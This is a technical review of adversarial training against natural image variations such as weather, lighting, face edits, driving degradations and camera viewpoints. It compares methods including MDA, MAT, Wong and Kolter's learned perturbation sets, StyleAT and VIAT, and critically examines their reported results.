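| Rain, accuracy | 66.1% | 70.2% | 0.016 |
| Rain, calibration error | not listed | not listed | 0.343 |

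Only the accuracy in rain differs significantly at the usual threshold of 0.05. A common correction for four tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which the result just misses. But five runs are too few to show that two methods are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in calibration error in rain runs from −2.2 to 5.4 points, so MAT could still have a sizeable advantage. The abstract states that MDA loses no statistically significant performance. That is true of three comparisons, but in the fourth MDA loses 4.1 points of accuracy in rain.

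MAT takes more computing time than MDA because each of its ten steps needs a pass forward and back through both the generator and the classifier, while MDA runs the generator once. In measured training time, MAT was the slowest, followed by MRT, MDA, pixel-noise training and ordinary training. MDA took longer than pixel-noise training, even though the latter runs ten steps of gradient search. The classifier here is tiny, so running the generator even once probably takes longer than several passes through the classifier. With a large classifier, the order of these two methods could change. The training method doesn't affect how fast the finished network runs, because the network no longer needs the generator.

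MDAT and MRAT are hybrids designed to test whether a better starting point improves the gradient search. MDAT starts the search from a random code, and MRAT from the worst of ten random codes. MRAT should find losses at least as high as MRT does if its gradient steps increase the loss, and it needs more computation than any other method. However, after training at severity 5, it scored 60.1% in level 5 rain, below the 62.8% of plain MAT. Both hybrids had small advantages in milder weather, where there was little room for improvement. In level 2 snow, MRAT scored 97.2% and pixel-noise training 96.6%. As in the earlier experiments on k, a more thorough inner search did not reliably produce a more accurate classifier.

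### Light or heavy weather in training

The severity of the generated weather mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In rain at level 5, lowering the generated severity from 5 to 2 raised MDA by 6.9 points and MAT by 7.4. Replacing MDA with MAT gained 3.6 points at severity 5 and 4.1 at severity 2.

The pattern was reversed for snow. On level 5 snow, MRT and MDAT did two to three points better when trained at severity 5 than at severity 2. Training at severity 2 gave slightly better calibration in mild snow. At level 2, MAT's calibration error was 3.6% when trained at severity 2 and 4.1% when trained at severity 5.

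Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the kind of weather. They do not explain why training on heavy rain works poorly for heavy rain. The generator may have learned from pictures in which rain hid much of the sign, so that its own pictures no longer showed the class clearly. A search for high losses would then favour the least readable signs. But MDA, which does not search, lost nearly as much as MAT, so the generator's poor pictures alone could account for most of the effect. Asking people to name the class of each generated sign would test this.

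The severity is therefore worth tuning before the inner search. Tuning it requires labelled pictures taken in bad weather, which are scarce in the situation Robey and colleagues had in mind. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues could compare both settings at level 5 only because CURE-TSR has labels at that level. They point out that their results come from one data set, two kinds of weather and a small classifier.

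## Lighting and faces: what a radius means in a learned family

Anyone can use a rotation formula to reproduce the set of images described by "robust up to 30 degrees". "Robust up to 3.9" is harder to interpret when the parameter is a code for a trained generator, because the code has no physical unit. In the MUNIT weather models, every entry of the code could range from −1 to 1, which left the meaning of the radius unresolved. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, chose the radius from data and set out two conditions that a learned nuisance set should meet.

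### A generator trained on pairs

Unlike MUNIT, Wong and Kolter's method needs paired images. Each pair has an image x and an altered version x̃, such as the same room under different lighting. Pairs are harder to collect, but they let the program compare each generated image with the real altered one.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three networks:

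- The encoder sees both x and x̃ and returns a normal distribution over codes, with mean m(x, x̃).
- The prior network sees only x and returns a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). It describes which codes are plausible before anyone has seen the altered picture.
- The decoder builds an altered picture from x and a code.

The decoder learns to reproduce x̃ from a code drawn from the encoder's distribution. Training also penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the prior. Without this penalty, the encoder could put its codes anywhere, and codes drawn from the prior might produce meaningless images.

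The nuisance parameter δ measures a code's position relative to the prior:

code = μ(x) + σ(x) · δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The multiplication is entry by entry, and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length. G(x, δ) is the decoder's output for this code, so ε is measured in standard deviations of the prior.

As with MUNIT, the set need not contain the original image. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where Wong and Kolter's classifier, trained only on decoder outputs, scored 94.6% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

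### Choosing the radius from held-out pairs

For each pair in a validation set, Wong and Kolter compute how far the encoder's mean lies from the prior's mean, and take the largest distance as the radius:

ε = max over held-out pairs of ‖(m(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖

If three pairs had distances of 2, 5 and 9, the radius would be 9. The rule errs toward a set that is too large, since one that is too small would understate the threat. But a single unusual pair can determine the radius. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images the rule gave ε = 28, although half of the distances were below 3.9 and three quarters were below 10.2.

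Different corruptions have codes at different distances, so shrinking the radius can exclude some corruptions entirely rather than make them all milder. A radius of 5 covers all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression in the data but leaves out frost, fog, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion. A network that is robust up to that radius may therefore have no resistance to fog.

### Two conditions for a good set

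Wong and Kolter's first condition is that the set contains a close copy of each real altered picture. For a pair (x, x̃) and a tolerance τ, some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε must bring G(x, δ) within τ of x̃. This matters for min-max training because the inner search covers only the variations in the set.

The other condition is that the real altered picture must have a high average likelihood when δ is drawn from a normal distribution cut off at radius ε. This matters for random augmentation, because the network would rarely train on a variation that the generator almost never produces.

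On CIFAR-10, the closest picture that gradient search found in the set had an average mean squared error of 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical difference of about 0.07 per value (the square root of 0.005), or 18 levels out of 255. Random codes gave a mean squared error of 0.029. This error should not be close to zero, because a random code may produce fog when the real picture is blurred.

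A theorem in the paper connects the first condition to the training objective. If the decoder reconstructs well and the encoder stays close to the prior, a code that reproduces the altered picture closely exists within the radius

Br + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

The radius r contains a chosen share of a standard normal distribution with k entries. Kᵢ limits the gap between encoder and prior in entry i, and B falls to 1 as the gaps close. The CIFAR-10 code has about 500 entries, so r is about 24 for a share of 95%. Even perfect training would therefore give no guarantee at a radius of 3.9. A second theorem covers average error over random codes, but its bound is larger by an exponential factor.

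Neither theorem limits how bad the worst picture in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a narrow peak of height a and width 2/a². With a = 10, the error reaches 10, but its average over a normally distributed code is about 0.04. Random draws land on the peak less than 1% of the time, whereas an adversary may search for it directly. So a generator with good average scores can still produce meaningless pictures for a few codes, and these are likely to have a high loss. A low maximum error would not be desirable in itself, though, since a set containing many rotations must include pictures far from any particular one.

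### The same images with a different epsilon

Suppose a generator has a code with two entries. The first adds 0.1 units of fog for each unit of code, and the second blurs the picture by 0.5 pixels for each unit. With a radius of ε = 2, the code (1.2, 1.6) is just permitted, because its length is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2. It gives 0.12 units of fog and 0.8 pixels of blur.

If we multiply both entries of every code by 10 and have the generator divide them by 10 before use, the code for the same picture becomes (12, 16), which has length 20.

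| Code | ε | Most fog | Most blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.2 | 1 pixel |
| Both entries × 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 1 pixel |
| Both entries × 10, radius unchanged | 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 pixel |
| Only the blur entry × 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 pixel |

The first two rows describe the same set of images, so a classifier has the same robust accuracy on both. In the last row, stretching one axis turns the disc of permitted codes into an ellipse, so no radius restores the original set. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) states that, in general, a distance between codes is identifiable only if it stays the same under every change of code that the model cannot distinguish.

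Dividing by the prior's standard deviation removes the simplest form of this problem. Multiplying all of a CVAE's codes by 10 scales μ(x) and σ(x) by the same factor and leaves δ unchanged. But retraining the model can still change the radius. Wong and Kolter modelled the same collection of lightings at three resolutions and obtained radii of 17, 25 and 21. For random pixel noise of up to 0.3 on MNIST digits, two network designs gave 28 and 29. The CIFAR-10 corruptions also gave 28, but this does not make them comparable in strength to the MNIST noise.

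### Robustness to learned corruptions

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Wong and Kolter used four blur, three weather and five digital corruptions, all at the highest severity. They left out the noise corruptions because these resemble ordinary pixel perturbations. The inner search took seven PGD steps on the code at the full radius of 28, and the test attack took 50 steps at smaller radii. "New" in the table refers to Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation changes, which were absent from training.

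| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | New | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Pixel noise (maximum norm) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Corrupted images from the data set | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random codes | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| PGD on codes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

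Using the generator improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images by about three to five points over training directly on the corrupted images. Searching for the worst code did not further improve accuracy on corrupted images. It helped only under attack, by about three points at the two smaller radii and 12 points at the largest.

In their discussion, Wong and Kolter compare 66% for PGD training at ε = 3.9 with 17.8% for training on the corrupted images. Their table lists 17.8% for the latter at ε = 10.2 and 37.2% at ε = 3.9, so the improvement from PGD training at ε = 3.9 is 29 points rather than 48.

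The attacks searched within a radius of 10.2, but a random code with about 500 entries has a length of about 22, so practically none of the random training codes fell in that region. How much this matters depends on how many of the entries the decoder uses.

The same generator supplied both the training images and the attacks, so the robust accuracies also depend on it. Even the best classifier dropped from 90.3% on real corruptions to 66.1% at a radius that covers only half of them. Much of the drop must come from generated pictures unlike any real corruption in the data, such as blends of several corruptions. Pixel-noise training did better than training on corrupted images at all three radii, which suggests that the worst generated pictures also contain fine patterns that resemble noise. Wong and Kolter judged by eye that the attack images still looked like reasonable corruptions.

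### Robustness to learned lighting

The second experiment used the Multi-Illumination dataset, which has photographs of about a thousand real scenes, including indoor ones, each under 25 lightings. No lighting counts as the unaltered one, so the CVAE learned from random pairs of lightings. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. The table gives the share of pixels labelled correctly. The three radii are the median, 75th percentile and maximum distances in the validation set.

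| Training | Real lightings | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| All real lightings | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random codes | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| PGD on codes | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Training on all the real lightings gave the best accuracy on real lightings and beat training on random generator codes at every radius. PGD training lowered accuracy on real lightings by 3.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 1.4 points at the median radius. The gain rose to 8.3 points at ε = 17, but at that radius dark shadows began to hide objects in the generated pictures. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be on pixels whose material nobody could identify from the altered picture. Whether PGD training is worthwhile depends largely on whether such shadows belong in the nuisance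 set.

### Declaring the attributes in advance

*Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where someone knows what will vary but has no examples of it. The user declares the attributes, such as an object's size and position or a picture's rotation, and a differentiable transformation model changes them. The model may be a formula or a generator trained on the ordinary training images.

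Their stated objective is the usual one, which looks for the highest loss within a distance ε of the original attributes. The algorithm they run does something different. Starting from each picture, it takes 10 or 15 gradient steps on the attributes to lower

classification loss − weight × (distance in features + distance in attributes)

The features are the network's internal description of the picture. The search therefore looks for a picture that is far from the original but still classified correctly by the network, whereas a worst-case search would raise the classification loss. The search also has no step that returns the attributes to a permitted set. How far they move depends on the weight, the step size and the number of steps, so the result can't be called robust up to any given ε. The algorithm adds the new pictures to the training data and repeats the procedure periodically.

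Keeping the classification loss low is meant to preserve the label, but this works only while the network's own predictions are reliable. In one experiment, the network classified the colour of a single object while a generator changed the object's size, shape, material and position. With a high distance weight, the generator put several objects of different colours into one picture, which then had no single correct label.

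Gokhale and colleagues rendered the images for this experiment, called CLEVR-Singles, and tested combinations of attributes absent from training. When size and position changed, accuracy was 89.9% with ordinary training, 94.5% with the best method based on pixel perturbations, and 95.2% with their method. On a test of material and position, the corresponding figures were 59.9%, 65.5% and 69.5%. Only the positions were new in that test, because both materials appeared everywhere in the training half of the scene.

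A second experiment used MNIST digits with random rotations of up to 45 degrees, shifts of up to 10 pixels and scale factors from 0.7 to 1.3. It included a direct comparison with Wong and Kolter's learned sets, in which pictures from those sets served as extra training data.

| Training | Rotation | Shift | Scale | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 27.7% | 95.8% | 21.9% |
| Learned set | 87.9% | 45.4% | 96.0% | 39.4% |
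| Attribute-guided | 84.9% | 53.0% | 96.1% | 41.4% |

Attribute-guided training was better on shifts and slightly better on the combination, but it barely improved on ordinary training for rotation. Gokhale and colleagues point out that the learned set had access to transformed digits during training, but their own method had the exact formula for the transformations, which is arguably a greater advantage. The comparison doesn't include random augmentation with the same formula, so it cannot show whether the search helped. Raising the number of generated pictures from 30% to 70% of the number of originals increased accuracy on the combination to about 51%.

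For CIFAR-10 corruptions at the highest severity, the only declared attributes were the amounts of blur and noise. Average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.3%, and accuracy on weather rose from 70.6% to 77.8%, although training included no weather corruptions. The category scores average about 74% on the 12 non-noise corruptions. Wong and Kolter reached 90.3% on these 12 with a different network and a generator trained on examples of them. Declaring attributes is useful when no such examples are available, but it seems to recover only a small part of the benefit they provide.

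### Bounding an edit to a face

In face recognition the label is a person's identity, which a large enough edit can change. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained recognition networks against edits such as ageing, a turned head or different lighting. The networks turn each photograph into a vector of features and accept two photographs as showing the same person when their vectors are similar enough. Shapira and colleagues set the similarity threshold so that the networks wrongly accept 1% of unedited pairs showing different people.

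Their attack, BoundStyle, works in the code space of StyleGAN3, a generator of realistic faces:

1. Find a code from which the generator reproduces the photograph, and fine-tune the generator to allow good edits while preserving the person's identity.
2. Add a random change δ of length at most ε to the code. (Shapira and colleagues call this bound β.)
3. Generate the edited face and compute how its similarity to another photograph of the same person depends on δ. Move δ in the direction that lowers the similarity.
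4. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to length ε. Repeat from step 3, up to 30 times.

The program divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies it by ε, so each gradient step is at least ε long and usually longer. Most gradient steps therefore end outside the ball, and step 4 moves the result back to its surface. So the attack mostly uses edits of full strength, although the nuisance set also includes milder ones.

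The bound limits distance in the generator's code space, which does not separate identity from appearance. Shapira and colleagues found that the main directions in which the attack moved the codes included apparent age, head pose and lighting, which can change without changing the person. They also included nose shape and face width, which people use to tell one person from another.

### Three branches of training

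StyleAT fine-tunes a recognition network with three losses, one for each branch. The clean branch uses unedited photographs. The latent branch uses faces edited by a shortened BoundStyle attack with three steps and ε = 3. The pixel branch adds pixel noise of up to 24/255 to these edited faces, using two steps of PGD.

The clean, latent and pixel losses each compare a photograph with another of the same person and with the batch's most similar photograph of someone else. Each loss falls to zero once the photograph's similarity to the first exceeds its similarity to the second by a set margin. For the ResNet, the three losses have weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, respectively.

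Shapira and colleagues added the pixel branch because of DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that edits faces with a diffusion model. They found that noise filters such as JPEG compression weaken DiffPrivate considerably but hardly affect BoundStyle, which suggests that DiffPrivate's edits contain hidden fine noise. The pixel branch raised accuracy against the strongest DiffPrivate edits by 9.3 points and changed accuracy against BoundStyle by at most about one point.

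The three-step training attack is much weaker than the 30-step test attack. At ε = 3, an undefended ResNet kept 51.2% accuracy after three steps and 39.5% after 30. But 30 steps take about eight seconds per image, which is too slow for training. Even with three steps, training one network took about four days on eight graphics processors, and preparing the codes and generators beforehand took about nine processor-days.

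Shapira and colleagues also asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table compares their answers with ResNet's accuracy on two face datasets, LFW and VGG-Face. The ResNet figures count only pairs that show the same person.

| ε | People | LFW, ordinary | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, ordinary | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | about 85% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
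| 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |

StyleAT kept clean accuracy and improved robust accuracy at every radius. The improvement is statistically clear on LFW from ε = 1.5 upwards, but on VGG-Face, which has only 156 pairs, the confidence intervals overlap at every radius. StyleAT also helped against DiffPrivate, which it had not seen in training, raising accuracy under the strongest edits from 33.8% to 47.2% on LFW but only from 17.4% to 18.1% on VGG-Face. According to the paper's introduction, StyleAT improves accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 28.6 points. When the attacker knows the defended network, the largest improvement in the paper's results is 15.3 points, for a second network called RepVGG.

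The human answers make the robust accuracies harder to interpret. Even the ordinary network accepted more of the edited pairs than people did at every radius. Part of the gap reflects people's lower accuracy on unedited faces, but at ε = 3 people answered two thirds of the time that the pair showed different people. A network that gives the same answer as most people then counts as fooled. Shapira and colleagues describe the highest radius as a stress test rather than a realistic setting, but they also used it for training.

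### Omitted variations and changed labels

A learned set can omit real variations, which makes robust accuracy too high because the attack never tests them. It can also include images whose correct label has changed, which makes robust accuracy too low because the evaluation counts correct predictions on those images as errors.

The two errors can cancel. Suppose a classifier is robust to every real variation on 70 of 100 test images. The learned set omits the variations that cause misclassification on 12 of the other 30, so these 12 wrongly count as robust. The set also contains edits that change the true label for 12 of the 70, and the classifier correctly changes its prediction, so these wrongly count as failures. The measured robust accuracy is still 70%, which is correct, although 24 images are counted wrongly.

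Raising ε reduces omissions but increases the number of changed labels. Wong and Kolter's rule of taking the largest distance favours coverage, but it cannot add variations that the data lack. The composition of the data also matters. When Robey ran a grid of codes through a generator trained on equal numbers of digits with red and blue backgrounds, half of the resulting pictures had red backgrounds and half had blue.

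The two errors also affect training differently. Omitting a variation leaves the classifier untrained on it, while including edits that change the correct label teaches the classifier to ignore real differences between classes. For faces, the second effect could be a security problem: if training teaches the network to match a face to its original owner even after edits have made it unrecognisable to people, the network may also become more likely to match strangers. StyleAT's robust accuracy would not reveal this, because it counts only pairs of the same person. The threshold limits false matches between unedited faces, but checking for false matches after editing would require a test on edited photographs of different people.

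Held-out pairs can reveal variation that a learned set omits, at least for the kinds of variation someone has collected. Checking whether a generated image still fits its original label requires human judgement. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) measures the share of valid generated images on which people still see the original label. Reporting this share for each ε would make robust accuracies from learned sets easier to interpret.

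Human judgement can also be used to roughly compare generators whose codes have unrelated scales. People recognised 48.2% of pairs after BoundStyle edits with ε = 2 and 47.0% after DiffPrivate edits with a bound of 6. At these settings, the ordinary ResNet kept 70.8% accuracy on LFW against BoundStyle and 33.8% against DiffPrivate. DiffPrivate thus reduced the network's accuracy much more for a similar loss of human recognition, which would be expected if it also adds noise that people do not see.

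## Driving and 3D scenes: searching through simulators and renderers

The image a driving system receives depends on where the cars are, where the camera points, and how the lens, sensor and software process the light. A nuisance parameter can describe any of these. It usually has a physical meaning, such as the position of a car or the width of a blur, unlike the latent code of a face generator. But searching for its worst value means going through the renderer or processing steps that turn it into an image.

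### Putting different degradations on one scale

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (2021), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained networks to predict a steering angle from a forward-facing camera image. They scored the networks by mean accuracy, which is the share of predictions within a tolerance of the recorded angle, averaged over six tolerances from 1.5 to 75 degrees. A prediction that is 5 degrees off is within four of the six tolerances, so it scores 67%.

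The nuisance parameters are the strengths of nine degradations: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts of the red, green, blue, hue, saturation and value channels. A shift moves every pixel's channel level towards one end of the range:

new level = (1 − α) × old level + α × end of range

With α = 1, the whole channel becomes constant and its information is lost.

A blur width and an α have different units, so Shen and colleagues convert both into a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained image network, Inception v3, turns each picture into a vector of features. For the clean and the degraded set, the program computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of these vectors, and then

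FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If degradation moves the mean from 3 to 5 and the standard deviation from 2 to 1, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

Shen and colleagues then measured how an ordinarily trained network's accuracy falls as the FID grows, and used this curve to choose the training levels. They started with ten candidate strengths for each degradation (and for each direction of a channel shift) and kept five, always including the weakest and strongest. Their program chose the other three so that the smallest gap between neighbouring levels, measured in accuracy and rescaled FID together, was as large as possible. The levels are therefore closer together where accuracy changes faster.

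Image changes with the same FID can harm the steering network by different amounts. For example, darkening and lightening a channel to the same FID gave different accuracies. The network was most sensitive to changes in the value channel and least sensitive to blur and noise. FID helps to space the levels, but finding the worst one still requires testing the network.

### Choosing the worst level without gradients

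There are 75 degraded copies of the data set: five each for blur, noise and distortion, and ten for each of the six channels. Training alternates between these steps:

1. Test the current network on validation pictures at all 75 levels.
2. For each of the nine degradations, select the level with the lowest accuracy.
3. Train for some epochs (passes through the data) on the nine selected copies together with the clean pictures, then return to step 1.

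A final stage trains on clean pictures only and stops if overall accuracy on clean and degraded validation pictures begins to fall.

The search does not need the derivative of the degradation, so it suits lens distortion, which is hard to differentiate. However, it is weaker because it picks one level for the whole data set instead of the worst level for each picture. The batch-wise selection in the printed version of MRT has the same weakness.

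The search also treats each degradation separately. Choosing one level for every degradation gives 5³ × 10⁶ = 125 million combinations, and training includes none of them. Shen and colleagues hoped the nine degradations would be building blocks, so a network robust to each could also handle their mixtures and snow or frost.

### Gains in points and relative gains

The table shows the average change in mean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training on SullyChen, a set of recorded drives. The unseen degradations, made with the ImageNet-C code, are motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog.

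| Training | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels at once | −0.44 | +19.97 | +11.97 | +7.92 |
| AugMix | −5.23 | +15.01 | +15.45 | +8.85 |
| Worst levels | +0.93 | +20.74 | +17.74 | +9.06 |
| Worst levels, frequency branch | +2.12 | +23.92 | +22.12 | +13.81 |

The frequency branch is an extra part of the network that receives the image's Fourier transform, which separates fine detail from broad patterns. It is independent of the inner search, and the rival methods did not have it. Without it, choosing the worst levels beat training on all levels by only 0.8 points on single degradations and 1.1 on unseen ones, but by 5.8 on combinations.

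The paper also reports that the network with the branch had 37.3% of the ordinary network's error on single degradations, 54.4% on combined ones and 61.6% on unseen ones.

The abstract's gains of "up to 87% and 77%" are in percentage points, not relative. They are the largest gains on any single test set of combined and unseen degradations, respectively, and both come from Audi's recordings. The average gains on those recordings were 62.4 and 32.7 points. The largest gain for a single degradation was 97.6 points, so the ordinary network must have scored at most 2.4% on that test set. On SullyChen, the largest gain for a single degradation came from images with the green channel at its maximum throughout, which resembles a broken sensor more than any lighting on a road.

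Accuracy on unseen weather improved unevenly. At the highest severity on SullyChen, it rose from 51.2% to 80.1% in frost and from 55.3% to 76.7% in snow, but only from 48.1% to 56.1% in fog. The tests score each picture separately, so they do not show whether small steering errors would accumulate in a moving car.

### Gradients through a renderer

Jain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*, changed the scene itself. Their transformation model has three parts. A de-renderer takes a picture of a road apart into a map of its regions, codes for textures, and the position, orientation and shape of the cars. The adversary alters this description, and a renderer turns it back into a picture:

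G(x, δ) = render(alter(de-render(x), δ))

Every part is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. If J contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each parameter, then

gradient in δ = Jᵀ × (gradient of the loss in the pixels)

Suppose that moving a car to the right changes two pixels at rates of 3 and −1, and that the loss rises by 0.2 and 0.4, respectively, per unit increase in each pixel's value. The loss then rises at a rate of 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the search moves the car to the right.

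The search targeted SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars and other road users. The search took six steps, each using only the signs of the gradient. More steps produced unintelligible pictures. Three viewers inspected the results to set the step sizes, which included 0.25 for weather and 0.01 for a car's position or orientation, in the renderer's own units.

Jain and colleagues measured success by mean average precision. A detector assigns a confidence to every box. Average precision summarises what fraction of the boxes are correct as the confidence threshold falls and the detector finds more objects. Mean average precision averages this score over object classes.

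In a trial with 50 pictures for each setting, changing a single kind of parameter barely affected precision, which stayed between 98.2% and 99.7%, compared with 99.4% on unaltered pictures. Changing position and orientation together lowered it to 82%, and also changing the cars' shape lowered it to 65.9%. As with colour changes, testing parameters one at a time would have missed nearly all of the failures.

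### What retraining recovered

In the main test, 882 pictures with altered position, orientation and shape reduced the detector's mean average precision from 85.95% to 57.78%. Recall, the share of objects that the detector finds, fell only from 93.63% to 93.17%. The detector probably gave too much confidence to wrong boxes, which fits the attack, since it raised the part of the loss that concerns confidence.

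Jain and colleagues kept the original boxes as the correct answers even when the search moved a car. If cars moved far enough, this would lower precision even if the detector made no mistakes. The steady recall suggests that most cars stayed close to their boxes, but the moves may still have affected precision.

For retraining, 1,547 altered pictures replaced as many unaltered ones.

| Training pictures | Precision on altered scenes |
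|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 57.78% |
| Unaltered and altered scenes | 72.76% |
| Unaltered and pixel noise | 56.7% |

Training on altered scenes restored 15 of the 28 lost points, while precision on unaltered pictures fell from 86.17% to 84.73%. Training on pixel noise gave no improvement, although pixel noise was by far the stronger attack and reduced the original detector's precision to 0.05%.

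The order of training mattered when the detector was tuned on both altered scenes and pixel noise. Tuning on altered scenes first gave 65.7% on altered scenes and 75.15% under noise. Tuning on noise first gave 73.8% on altered scenes but only 7.65% under noise, so the second round of tuning removed nearly all protection against noise.

This was one round of augmentation, not full min-max training. The search targeted the original detector, and the retrained one seems to have been tested on the same 882 pictures. A new search against the retrained detector might find more failures, so 72.76% is best read as an upper bound on its precision under attack. Jain and colleagues left repeating the search and retraining to future work.

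### Bad camera positions

An object can also look unfamiliar because of the camera's position. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 detailed 3D models, mostly vehicles, in random positions and orientations. Inception v3 classified a median of 3.09% of the poses correctly. Many of these poses were upside down or far from the camera, so the figure does not describe ordinary traffic. But turning an object by about 10 degrees could also cause an error. Adding the poses that caused errors to the training data did little to improve accuracy on new objects of the same classes.

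In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) used far more objects. They took 1,000 synthetic models from 100 ImageNet classes and kept a tenth of them for testing. For each object, they trained a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To colour a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points that nothing hides. The nuisance parameter has six entries, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. The camera can turn all the way around the object.

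### Why search for a distribution

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) looks for a probability distribution p over camera positions instead of the single worst position. For each object, the inner problem is

maximise over p: E( ℓ(G(δ), y; w) ) + λ H(p), with δ drawn from p

Here G(δ) is the picture of the object from viewpoint δ, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Without the entropy term, the best p would put all its weight on the viewpoint with the highest loss, because an average loss can never exceed the highest loss.

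Ruan and colleagues give two reasons for seeking a spread of bad viewpoints rather than a single one. A NeRF is an imperfect copy of an object, so a single viewpoint may have a high loss because of a rendering error, while a region of bad viewpoints is more likely to exist for the real object. The loss also has several peaks, and a network trained on one of them may remain weak at the others.

If p could take any form, the solution would be proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). Ruan and colleagues set λ = 0.01, so two viewpoints with losses of 2.0 and 1.9 would receive densities in the ratio e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. At this λ, the entropy term alone spreads p very little. Most of the spread probably comes from the shape they impose on p and from the short search.

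That shape is a mixture of 15 normal distributions, so p can cover several peaks at once. An earlier method, ViewFool, used only one. In tests of the attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, going from one to five components raised the entropy from −10.17 to −0.69. Mixing five equally narrow peaks can add at most log 5 (about 1.6), so the peaks must also have become wider. The share of sampled viewpoints that fooled the network hardly changed (92.13% and 91.56%).

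The search, called GMVFool, draws 100 viewpoints from the current mixture, renders them, and moves the mixture towards those with high loss. It does not use the renderer's gradient, because passing gradients through a whole NeRF picture takes too much memory. In the first epoch, it runs 50 rounds for each object. In later epochs, it runs ten rounds for only one object per class. Objects of the same class tend to have similar bad viewpoints, so half of the time the training views come from another object's mixture, which keeps them varied.

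### Results for viewpoint training

The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes and on rendered views of held-out objects that the two searches selected.

| Training | ResNet-50: photographs | ViewFool | GMVFool | ViT-B/16: photographs | ViewFool | GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.60% | 8.28% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 25.70% | 29.10% |
| Random views | 85.82% | 34.80% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 62.03% | 67.34% |
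| VIAT, one normal distribution | 85.66% | 55.12% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 79.53% | 82.03% |
| VIAT, mixture | 85.70% | 59.84% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 82.81% | 83.13% |

With ResNet-50, training on random views added about 25 points of accuracy under attack, and the search added about 25 more, without lowering accuracy on photographs. Using the mixture instead of a single normal distribution added only 0.9 to 4.7 points. The experiment reports no results for training on the single worst viewpoint, so it does not directly test whether a distribution is needed. ViewFool's distribution is narrow enough to be close to a single viewpoint, and training on it already gives most of the benefit.

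These scores are averages over viewpoints drawn from the harmful distribution, not robust accuracies over the whole nuisance set.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained eight networks in a longer version of the work, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, and tested them on ImageNet-V+, a set of 100,000 harmful views that they had found by attacking a ViT-B/16. Convolutional networks gained 14 to 24 points and transformers 44 to 64. But the pictures show the same 1,000 objects, most of which were in the training set, so the gains are weak evidence of how the networks would handle new objects. The largest CLIP model they tested scored 81.96% on ImageNet photographs but only 48.49% on ImageNet-V+.

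### Gradients, parameters and cost

| | Steering | SqueezeDet | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | nine degradation strengths | position, orientation and shape of cars | six camera parameters |
| Gradient | none | exact, through the renderer | estimated from samples |
| One search covers | the whole data set | one picture | one object |
| Work per search | 75 validation tests | six steps | 5,000 renders at first, 1,000 per update |

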